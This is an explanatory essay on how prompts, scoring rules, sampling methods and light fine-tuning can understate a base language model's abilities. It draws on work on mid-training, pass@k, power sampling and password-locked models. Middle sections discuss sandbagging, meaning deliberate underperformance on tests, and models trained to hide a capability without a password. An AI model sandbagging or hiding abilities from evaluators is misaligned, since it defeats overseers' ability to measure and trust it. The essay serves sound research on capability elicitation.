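# Why prompting alone can understate what a base language model can do

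## What a base model is and how prompts test it

A language model is a program that reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Developers train it on trillions of tokens of web pages, textbooks, papers and code. At each position in the text, they adjust the model's parameters to give a little more probability to the token that actually came next. This stage is called pretraining, and a *base model* is the model it produces, before any training to follow instructions. Chatbots and coding assistants generally start out as base models.

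Researchers measure what base models can do by giving them prompts and scoring the output, and the scores tend to be low. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models of the Llama family with counterparts that had received further training, using recent mathematics tests. The base models scored far lower, and their scores were too close together to distinguish one version from another clearly. Luan and colleagues attribute this to weak instruction following, since in their view a model acquires more of its knowledge in pretraining than afterwards. That is plausible, but the comparison alone cannot confirm it, because the further training may also have taught the counterparts some mathematics.

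### Next-token prediction and post-training

To generate text from a base model, a program uses the model's probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature can make more or less even. This process has no special step for answering questions, so a prompt that ends with a question gets a good answer only to the extent that a good answer is a likely continuation.

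Post-training changes which continuations are likely. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes the usual steps. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only the response's tokens count towards the loss (the error that training reduces). Preference tuning then takes a preferred and a rejected response to the same request and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Some developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Chan and colleagues count this as post-training even when it starts directly from a base model. A model that has had any post-training is an *instruct model*.

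During instruction tuning, developers wrap each conversation in a *chat template*, a fixed set of markers that includes one to open the user's turn and another to open the assistant's. In the training data, a successful response always follows the assistant's marker, so the marker later cues the model to produce one. A base model in the strict sense has not been trained on these markers, so they don't have this effect on it.

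### Why "base" is now a loose word

Chan and colleagues use "base" only for models trained solely on unlabelled text. Many recent models called "base" do not fit that definition. Developers now often add *mid-training* between general pretraining and post-training, a late stage that uses a smaller, more carefully selected dataset. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between the two. It also notes that the data often include code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions, mixed with ordinary pretraining text.

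*Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, a survey by Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), reports that question-and-answer material is increasingly common in mid-training. The data mixes it lists include chat and instruction collections such as UltraChat and OpenOrca and, for the model OLMo 2, the training questions of GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic problems. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) go further with OLMo 2's successor, Olmo 3 Base, which they describe in *Olmo 3*. The model had up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and then 100 billion tokens of mid-training. They deliberately put instructions and "thinking traces" (reasoning written out before an answer) into the mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training.

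A late stage of training can greatly raise a base model's test scores. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), by the Alice AI Team at the Russian company Yandex, describes a model trained in four stages. The last stage used 280 billion tokens of material for reasoning and for work as an agent. The agent material consists largely of transcripts in which a model calls tools and reads the results. The team tested the model before and after this stage on the 2026 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Given 32 attempts at each problem, the earlier version solved 33.3% of the problems at least once and the later version solved 96.7%. Neither version had been through post-training, so either could be called "the base model", but Yandex released only the later one.

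Other developers define the base model differently. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, a report from the chip company NVIDIA, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) use the term for the model that goes into mid-training. They describe mid-training as a stage that frontier models now include, and *MidTool* (2026) names the teams behind GLM and Tongyi DeepResearch among those that use agent data in it. NVIDIA's mid-training data includes more than a million records of agents at work, which make up about 10% of the tokens and are written in the chat template of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. A model trained this way has seen chat markers many times before post-training begins.

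In practice, "base model" is therefore a broad term for any model that has not yet had post-training. But a base model's score is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of mid-training the model has had. A low score is stronger evidence of a missing skill if the model has already trained on a million agent transcripts than if it has seen almost none.

### Examples in the prompt, and programs around the model

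A *zero-shot* prompt contains the test item and no solved examples. A *few-shot* prompt shows a few solved examples, then the test item in the same layout with its answer left blank. A *one-shot* prompt shows only one example. The examples are part of the text that the model continues, and the model's parameters do not change. The number of examples varies even within one laboratory. The Alice AI Team used five for most knowledge tests, one for programming, and none for its hardest mathematics problems.

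Some tasks need more than one reply. To fix a software bug, for example, a model has to read files, edit them, run tests and respond to the results. A *scaffold* is a program that lets a model do this. It gives the model the task and a description of the available tools, finds the command in the model's output, runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or when the loop reaches a set limit. Singhal and colleagues draw their training records from more than ten scaffolds, including OpenHands, SWE-agent, Codex and Claude Code, each with its own instructions and tool definitions.

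### Three ways to score an answer

A test also needs a rule for scoring the model's output. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop a popular open-source library for such tests, describe the usual rules in detail in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024).

*Letter scoring* is the format used by MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The prompt gives the question, lists the options labeled A to D and ends with "Answer:". The tester compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token and counts the most probable letter as the model's choice. Because each letter is a single token, each question needs only one run of the model.

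*Full-text scoring* usually leaves the list of options out. The prompt gives the question and "Answer:", and the tester works out how probable the whole text of each option is as a continuation. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* made up of *m* tokens, the quantity is

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

To score an answer, the tester adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so each further token lowers the sum, and the raw sum tends to favour short answers. The common remedy is to divide by the answer's length in tokens or bytes. A rarer one is to subtract the answer's log-probability without the question, so that the score reflects how much more likely the question made the answer. In a hybrid method, the prompt lists the lettered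 options, but the tester compares the probabilities of their full texts.

In *generation*, the model writes a response. A program called the *answer extractor* then searches the text for a final answer, often by matching a fixed pattern, and compares it with the answer key.

These rules can disagree about the same model, as this example with invented probabilities shows. The question is why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden spoon in the same room, and the correct answer is B. Each word counts as one token to keep the arithmetic simple.

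| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the full text | Log-probability sum | Words | Sum divided by words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. It is colder | 0.12 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 3 | −1.54 |
| B. Metal carries heat away from the hand faster | 0.11 | 0.00066 | −7.33 | 8 | −0.92 |
| C. Wood gives off heat of its own | 0.15 | 0.0000001 | −16.12 | 7 | −2.30 |
| D. Metal stores the cold | 0.10 | 0.00000625 | −11.98 | 4 | −3.00 |

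Letter scoring gives C, which is wrong. The four option letters have nearly equal probabilities, and together they account for less than half of the total probability. Letter scoring ignores the rest, which is on tokens that are not option letters.

The raw sum for the full texts gives A, which is also wrong. The three words of A have probabilities of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.10, and their product is 0.01. Each of the eight words of B has a probability of 0.40, so B is more predictable per word, but its product is only 0.00066 because it has more words. Dividing the sum by length corrects for this and gives B, which is right.

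For generation, suppose the prompt lists the options, followed by a cue to reason step by step. The model writes that both spoons are at room temperature, that metal conducts heat better, and that the answer is B. It then continues, as a page of exam questions would, with a new question and the answer D. An extractor that takes the last letter in the text returns D, which is marked wrong, while one that stops at the start of the new question returns the correct answer, B. Luan and colleagues found this kind of runaway text in real base models, and they stop generation as soon as the word "Problem:" appears.

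Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy could change by more than 20 percentage points with the style of the prompt and of the strings compared. They consider probability scoring especially helpful for base models because it can rank models usefully even when they cannot yet write a good answer. Generation is closer to how people use language models, and it is the only option when a company's interface hides the probabilities. But an answer may be marked wrong either because it is wrong or because its format was unexpected, and outsiders cannot tell which without the model's output and the code that extracts the answer.

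Tasks with many steps usually have no list of options to rank, but probabilities can still help. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, tracks progress during pretraining and mid-training by the probability that the model gives to held-out records of competent agents. It measures this in *bits per byte*, the negative base-2 log-probability of the text divided by its length in bytes, so lower is better. This requires no generated text and no extractor, but it measures how well the model predicts someone else's successful work, which is different from finishing the job itself.

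### What a low score leaves open

Developers test base models to guide pretraining, for instance to compare data mixtures, study how performance grows with scale, or choose which saved version to post-train. Some safety researchers want base-model scores to compare with those of a finished model that might hide its abilities.

Either use can go wrong if a low score comes from the test rather than the model. The Alice AI Team found an example in DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which has more than three times as many parameters as the team's own model. On zero-shot tests of competition mathematics and programming, the DeepSeek model scored close to zero in every setting the team tried, and the team left it out of the comparison. Yet on LiveCodeBench, one of the same programming tests, it solved 38.1% of the problems on the first attempt when the prompt contained one worked example. The sampling settings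 also differed between the two runs, so the example may not account for all of the improvement. Still, someone who saw only the zero-shot result could easily have concluded that the model couldn't program.

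## What it means for an ability to be present but not shown

The DeepSeek model has two programming scores, near zero and 38.1%. Which one shows its true ability depends on which test setups count.

### Latent ability and underelicitation

An *elicitation method* covers everything that goes into getting answers from a model: the prompt, the sampling settings, any scaffold, the rule for reading the answer and sometimes a little further training. Let $E$ be a set of such methods, and let $S(e)$ be the model's score on a test with method $e$. The model's *latent ability* on that test, relative to $E$, is the best score that any method in the set produces. The *underelicitation* of a particular setup $e_0$ is the distance by which its score falls short of that best score:

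$$A_E = \max_{e \in E} S(e), \qquad U_E(e_0) = A_E - S(e_0)$$

Suppose $E$ contains only the two setups for the DeepSeek model. Its latent ability is then 38.1%, and the zero-shot setup has an underelicitation of about 38 points. If someone later finds a prompt that gets 50% and adds it to $E$, the latent ability rises to 50% even though the model hasn't changed, and the setup that had looked best now has an underelicitation of about 12 points.

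Testers can try only a few of the methods in any interesting set, so the best score they find is usually a lower bound on what the model can do. But if a tester tries a hundred prompts on a short test, one may win by luck, and its score will overstate the model's ability. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half.

The set $E$ has to leave out methods that supply what the test is supposed to measure. If $E$ contained every possible method, it would include prompts that contain the answers, training on the answer key, and sampling until a correct answer turns up by chance. Almost any model would then score 100%.

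*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) draws this line informally for prompts. In the paper's terms, a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good responses across typical inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it does so for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself provide the capability. If the task is to translate single French words, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary.

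Their definition leaves out fine-tuning because it covers what people can do with a model through prompts alone. Anyone who has the model's parameters can also fine-tune it, so a developer that plans to publish them needs to consider fine-tuning too. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since there may be a better prompt that nobody has found.

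### Other reasons for a low score

The simplest reason for a low score is that the model lacks the ability, in which case no method in the set raises the score much. A model with safety training may also score low because it refuses questions it could answer. Testers can usually see refusals in the output, and developers can avoid them by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists prompting such a version and fine-tuning on the particular task as two common elicitation methods.

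Sandbagging, which means scoring low on purpose, is harder to see because a deliberately wrong answer can look like an honest mistake. In the formula, refusal and sandbagging produce a gap just as a badly laid-out prompt does, so the size of the gap is not enough to identify its cause. The remedies differ, since a clearer prompt may fix a formatting failure but do nothing about sandbagging. The term underelicitation is therefore best kept for a shortfall that comes from the test setup.

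Training can also *add* an ability. If a model learns chemistry during fine-tuning and then passes a chemistry test, its earlier low score was accurate. This case is the hardest to distinguish from underelicitation, because the score rises after training in both.

### Models with a known hidden ability

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability a test has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models whose hidden ability they knew. For programming, they started with a strong model, DeepSeek-7B-Coder, and a much weaker one, Pythia-1B. They fine-tuned a copy of the strong model on solutions by GPT-4, then fine-tuned the weak model to imitate that copy so that it would at least attempt the problems. Finally, they trained another copy of the strong model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and weak answers otherwise.

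The result is a *password-locked model*. Its score with the password is the known maximum, and the experiment measures how much of that score an elicitation method can recover without the password. The team used 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 competition mathematics problems, 3,726 exercises in explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They kept 30% of each set for elicitation and 20% for evaluation.

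Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On the tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred, perhaps because each answer contains so little text to learn from. The score stayed well below the ceiling only on the code explanations. The team had used reinforcement learning to produce the strong version for that task, and the locked model probably could not imitate the reference explanations well.

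Good demonstrations are not always available, so the team also tried demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The locked models then scored higher than Llama 7B but often far below their ceiling. In another experiment, the models got no demonstrations, only feedback on whether each of their answers was right. In each of 50 rounds, the team collected 640 answers, picked the best 64 and trained the model on them. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code explanation. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model, imitating Pythia-1B, was so rarely right that there was little to reward.

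A model locked by a short fine-tuning run might be unusually easy to unlock. To check, the team trained small, 18-million-parameter models on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence, locking some from the start of training and others afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent, but they still needed only a small amount.

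These experiments compare fine-tuning methods and are a poor guide to prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this, since they did not try to make the locks resist clever prompts. In the MMLU experiment, the locked model answered badly even though the prompt included a correctly solved example, but only because it had been trained to do so.

A locked model has been trained to show the strong behaviour, so that behaviour may be easier to bring out than an ability a base model has picked up from scattered documents. The results are good evidence that a little fine-tuning can bring out an ability that ordinary prompts miss, but weaker evidence that an ability is missing when fine-tuning fails to bring it out.

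### Eliciting or teaching

A password-locked model is built to have the ability it hides. When an ordinary base model's score jumps after fine-tuning, the training may have elicited an existing ability or taught a new one, and researchers have to work out which.

One approach is to limit how much training can change the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned version, then trains only a small number of randomly chosen parameters and checks how much of the gap closes. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families.

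Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got a similar result with reinforcement learning. They brought a version of Qwen2.5 with about 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 parameters (26 bytes). That final score alone does not show how much the 13 parameters added. But on harder mathematics tests, including AIME, they recovered 90% of the improvement from training while adjusting a thousandth of the usual number of parameters.

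The argument for calling this elicitation is that the update is too small to store much. Twenty-six bytes is 208 bits, and an answer to a four-option question takes two bits, so the update could hold the answers to at most 104 such questions, and far fewer of the numerical answers that GSM8K calls for. That is too little to store how to do arithmetic, but enough for something like "work through the problem in steps and then state the result", provided the rest of the model can already do the arithmetic.

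This is a strong argument against memorised answers, but the model could still have learned a short new rule. "Give the answer in base seven", for example, takes few bits to specify, and a model that learns to do it has combined existing skills in a way it may never have managed before. Whether to call that eliciting or teaching is partly a choice of words. Closing up to half of a gap also leaves at least half open, and the remainder may consist of things the model did not know.

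Needing very little training data is also evidence that a model already had an ability. One demonstration cannot teach a model to program, so when one demonstration restores most of a locked model's programming score, the skill must have been there already. But needing many examples does not show that an ability was absent. The locked models needed hundreds of MMLU examples to recover an ability they certainly had. A model can need more data because each example carries little information about the desired format or behaviour.

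Whether the training data contain answers also matters. A worked solution can teach a model a method, while a signal that an answer was right or wrong contains at most one bit of information. Reinforcement learning that uses only this signal therefore looks more like elicitation. Morris and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance as reinforcement learning, plausibly because it also trains the model to copy the examples' wording.

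*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that what matters is whether training makes behaviours already within the model's reach more likely or widens the set of behaviours within reach. The type of training does not settle which has happened. Training on good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify behaviour that was already there, but over enough attempts, many one-bit reward signals can add up to a lot of information.

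A third clue is transfer to tasks outside the training data. Greenblatt and colleagues locked a single model on both programming and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations from one of them. Its score rose on the other as well, even when the two had different passwords. Programming solutions contain no answers to competition mathematics, so the training cannot have supplied them. But training on a kind of problem that had never been part of the lock was not very effective, so some of the transfer may reflect how the lock was made. The training could also have taught skills that are useful in both subjects, as learning algebra helps with physics, so transfer is stronger evidence against memorised answers than against teaching.

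*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that accuracy, loss and the number of examples needed do not cleanly separate the two cases, and proposes a measure of how much predictive information a model absorbs from its training data. Let $\theta_{i-1}$ be the model's parameters before it trains on example $i$, and $\theta_n$ its parameters at the end. For inputs $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, the measure is

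$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i) \; - \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_n}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The first sum measures how surprising each answer was when the model reached it in training, and the second measures how surprising the same answers are to the finished model. An invented example shows why this could help. A model trains on 1,000 four-option questions, and its surprise per answer starts at 2 bits (pure guessing) and ends at 0.2. If surprise drops to 0.2 after five questions, the first sum is 209 bits and the second is 200, so the model has absorbed the difference of 9 bits. If surprise falls evenly over all 1,000 questions, the first sum is about 1,100 bits, and the model has absorbed about 900.

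The fast drop looks like a model learning what kind of answer the test requires, while the slow drop looks like a model learning facts one at a time. However, the evidence for this reading comes from toy models, and the MMLU result for locked models is a warning that learning can also be slow when there is nothing new to learn.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Repeated sampling needs no training. A tester lets the model try each problem many times and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The score is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. To estimate it, the tester draws $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counts the correct ones, $c$. For one problem, the standard unbiased estimate is

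$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. With 8 samples of which 1 is correct, pass@1 is $1 - 7/8$, or 12.5%. For pass@4, there are 70 ways to choose four samples from eight, and 35 of them leave out the correct one, so the estimate is 50%. Plugging the success rate of 1/8 into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead gives 41.4%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. The test score is the mean of the pass@k estimates over all problems.

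Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. Their mathematics experiments started from base models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, which deliberately included no solved examples. The trained versions did better on the first attempt, but as $k$ rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and passed them on every mathematics test. On the Minerva test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

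The base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text under these conditions, but with enough samples they also produced correct solutions in the right format. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning they studied makes good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. As further evidence, they found that the base model gave high probability to solutions written by its trained version, though they checked only two problems. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised the score at every $k$, which suggests that it taught the model something new. They report similar curves for programming and for problems with images, but the starting models there had already been instruction-tuned.

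A correct final answer can come from bad reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had answered 25 such problems correctly, and 24 had at least one sound solution. On AIME 2024, the count was five out of six, with one more case too unclear to judge. This suggests that the base model could solve most of those problems through sound reasoning, but the sample is small.

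Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, show how badly guessing can distort pass@k. They used a set of probability problems with only about 30 different answers in the test. Before their reinforcement learning, the instruct model they started with reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 samples. Blind guessing among 30 equally likely answers would solve 98.7% of such problems in 128 attempts.

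They propose to count the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts, a score they call Cover@τ, where τ is the required share. The two measures are closely related. If $G(\tau)$ is the fraction of problems that a model solves with success rate at least τ, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, the share of problems a model solves at least a fraction τ of the time. Large values of $k$ put nearly all the weight on very low success rates. At $k = 256$, more than 92% of the weight falls on success rates below 1%. Results differ at stricter thresholds. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the starting model solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. After GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning,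 it solved 22.7% and 12.0%.

The guessing objection is weaker when there are many possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would solve about 23% of the problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Base 512 attempts at each of 120 AIME problems. Its estimated pass@1 was 10.3% and its pass@256 was 61.6%, about the same as the 61.4% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Chance probably contributed something, since a half-finished solution narrows the range and makes the model's guesses better than blind, but it is unlikely to explain the whole score. Lucky guesses are hardly a concern for programs that must pass a set of tests.

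Under the definition, $k$ is part of the elicitation method. An ability that appears once in 256 attempts is useful to someone who can check answers easily, for example by running tests on code, but not to someone who needs the first answer to be right. Neither pass@1 nor pass@256 measures the model's ability in general, and anyone basing a claim on pass@256 should state that it allows 256 attempts and a perfect check.

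### Changing how the model samples

Changing how tokens are picked can also improve a single answer. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get the benefit of reinforcement learning from base models without any training. They reasoned that reinforcement learning may mostly make a model favour solutions it already gave a relatively high probability. If so, a sampler could do the same by drawing whole responses in proportion to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is the base model's probability for the response $x$ and $\alpha$ is greater than one. They call this *power sampling* and used $\alpha = 4$.

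Power sampling resembles sampling at a low temperature, but low temperature sharpens each choice of token separately, which can lead to different responses. For example, an invented model might write two tokens, each either *a* or *b*, and give *ab* a probability of 0.40, *ba* 0.30 and *bb* 0.30. Ordinary sampling starts with *a* 40% of the time. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling compares $0.4^4$ with $0.6^4$ and starts with *a* only 16% of the time. Power sampling with the same α compares $0.4^4$ with $0.3^4 + 0.3^4$ and starts with *a* 61% of the time, because *a* leads to the single most likely response. In a mathematics problem, the first token *b* would correspond to a popular first step after which no single continuation is very likely.

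Nobody can compute the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the result. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps the new version $x'$ in place of the old version $x$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

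where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ when the current version is $x$. After ten such attempts, the program adds the next block. It never sees the correct answer. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

These are the percentages of correct single answers for the two base models. HumanEval is a programming test, and GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions. The GRPO versions had trained only on mathematics problems.

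| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

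On MATH500, ordinary sampling underelicits Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4 points if the set of methods includes low temperature, and by 25.2 points if it also includes power sampling. Low temperature, which needs no extra compute, accounts for about three-fifths to three-quarters of the gain in every row. Much of these base models' apparent shortfall therefore came from sampling them at too high a temperature. Karan and Du's largest gain, from 21.3% to 73.2% on HumanEval, came from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. They call it a base model, but its name shows that it had been instruction-tuned.

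Later work has made the method more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) builds several candidate responses in parallel and uses weights to correct their proportions. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the rewriting on positions where the next-token prediction is uncertain.

Other replies have found limits. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) tested sampling eight responses and taking the most common answer. Switching from ordinary to power sampling lowered the accuracy of this vote in seven of nine combinations of model and test. This can happen even when correct responses become more frequent overall. Suppose the share of correct responses rises from 60% to 100% on one problem and falls from 45% to 20% on another, where the correct answer used to be the most common. The average share has gone up, but the vote now gets one problem right instead of two.

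Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer base models. On MATH500, power sampling beat ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 by 2.4 to 3.5 points, far less than the gain from reinforcement learning. It gave no consistent benefit on AIME, where Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems with power sampling and 16.7% with greedy decoding. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME responses that ended without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and roughly doubled the share that ended in repetition. It can evidently find good solutions that already have high probability under the base model, but it is not a substitute for training when problems are hard and solutions are long.

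The same team also tried to locate more directly what reinforcement learning had added. At each step they compared the base model's most likely next token with the trained version's. Where the two differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained version's token, and everywhere else they sampled from the base model. On the 120 AIME problems, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained version's 19.3%. But responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, roughly 250 of which came from the trained version. Those tokens may well carry information that the base model lacks, so the result doesn't show that the base model could have scored 18.4% by itself.

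The first of those borrowed tokens was always "Alright", the trained version's usual opening word. So the team tried *prefilling*, or writing the start of the response for the model, and gave the base model only that word. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the whole gain from reinforcement learning. "Alright" contains no mathematics, so it cannot have taught the model any. Without it, the base model opened its responses in many different ways, often by computing immediately or by writing more of the chat template. But rules that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the trained version's pauses for checking, cut accuracy by more than half.

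## How a base model reads the prompt as a document to continue

A base model continues a prompt the way similar documents in its training data continued. It does well on a test only if it can find the right answer and the prompt looks like a document in which the right answer comes next. "Alright" probably helped Qwen3-4B-Base because careful worked solutions often follow a word like that in its training data.

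### One question in three documents

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a base model can handle percentages and asks, "A shirt costs $80 after a 20% discount. What was the original price?" The right answer is $100. A common mistake is to add 20% of $80 back on, which gives $96.

If the prompt contains only the question, many continuations are plausible. A worksheet would continue with the next question, a multiple-choice test would list options, and a tutoring page would work through the solution. A model that writes a new question, such as "A pair of shoes costs $60 after...", has made a sensible prediction for a worksheet, but it scores zero because it hasn't answered the original question.

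Now suppose the prompt looks like the last page of an exam paper, with the heading "Answer key", the question repeated, and "Answer:" at the end. Answer keys are nearly always right, so the likely next text is the correct price, as far as the model can work it out. Writing a test as a document whose natural continuation is the answer is called *completion framing*.

In a third version, someone posts the question on a homework forum, and the prompt ends where the first reply begins. First replies are often right, but some are jokes, some ask what the poster has tried, and some give the wrong answer, $96. A model could predict such a thread well, including the mistake and a later correction, and still be marked wrong if the scorer takes the first number.

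For a prompt $x$ and possible kinds of document $d$, the effect of the frame can be written as

$$P(\text{right answer next} \mid x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, P(\text{right answer next} \mid x, d)$$

The first factor is the weight that the prompt gives to each kind of document, and the second is the chance that the right answer comes next in a document of that kind. These invented numbers show how they combine:

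| Kind of document | Chance of the right answer next | Weight after bare question | Weight after answer key | Weight after forum post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worksheet without answers | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Solutions or answer key | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Forum thread | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| **Probability of the right answer** | | **0.31** | **0.85** | **0.51** |

The model is equally good at percentages in all three cases, and only the weights differ. The result is a weighted average, so no frame can raise it above 0.90, the figure for the most favourable kind of document. If the model could not do percentages, that figure would also be low, and a better frame would not help much. The formula is a simplification, since a real model makes one prediction and need not calculate the two factors separately.

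### Notation and the quality of the surrounding text

Some skills appear in the training data mostly in a special notation. Chess players record games in PGN format, which lists the players, their ratings and the result, followed by moves such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". If a prompt gives the first 20 moves of a game in this format, the next item is almost certain to be a legal move. If the prompt describes the same position in ordinary sentences and asks what White should play, it resembles a much rarer kind of text, and the next words may well be general commentary. A base model trained on many game records could therefore play reasonable moves in PGN and poor ones in prose, and a tester who tried only prose might conclude that the model couldn't play chess.

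The header of the game record could matter too. Beginners blunder often, so a model that predicts their games accurately will predict blunders. A header that lists both players at 2700, a grandmaster-level rating, makes strong moves more likely than one that lists them at 900.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) provides an early measurement of how buggy code in a prompt affects the code a model writes next. It studied Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained code with subtle bugs than when it contained correct code, even if the prompt also included an instruction to write correct code. The effect was larger in larger models, perhaps because they were better not only at programming but also at matching the code around them.

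### Plausible text and correct text

Chan and colleagues think that this gap between plausible and correct text undermines much of the research on reasoning in base models. They start from a general principle of machine learning, that a test should measure what a system has learned to do. They imagine image classifiers trained only to tell benign tumours from malignant ones. A researcher uses them to predict patients' gender and finds that they do worse on older patients. Chan and colleagues argue that this result would not show that such classifiers have a bias in predicting gender, or that they would still do worse on older patients if someone trained them for that task.

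They then apply the principle to base models. Pretraining rewards only good text prediction, which they call linguistic plausibility, and does not separately reward true statements or valid reasoning. They therefore describe any ability to reason well as "purely incidental" to the objective.

Chan and colleagues argue that even well-chosen training text contains deliberate wrong answers, though most plausible answers in it may be correct. For example, a textbook may pose a question, give a wrong answer and then explain the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern may continue a multiple-choice question with "C. The answer is incorrect because...", and a scorer that reads only the "C" will record an error. They found such passages in the pretraining data for OLMo 2, including a common mistake about supply and demand and a faulty solution to a Bayesian inference problem. They have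 also seen base models turn an answer into part of a new question, which asks whether the answer above is true or false. Telling the model to answer correctly does not rule out such continuations, because they can follow that instruction naturally.

Chan and colleagues conclude that a base model's wrong output may not be a failed attempt at the right answer. Unless researchers can rule this out, they cannot tell a reasoning error from a continuation that was never an answer. Chan and colleagues call this the instruction-following confound. Post-training reduces it because its training examples consistently show successful responses to requests. A mistake by an instruct model is therefore better evidence of a missing skill, though not proof. They also warn against assuming that errors found in base models will survive post-training.

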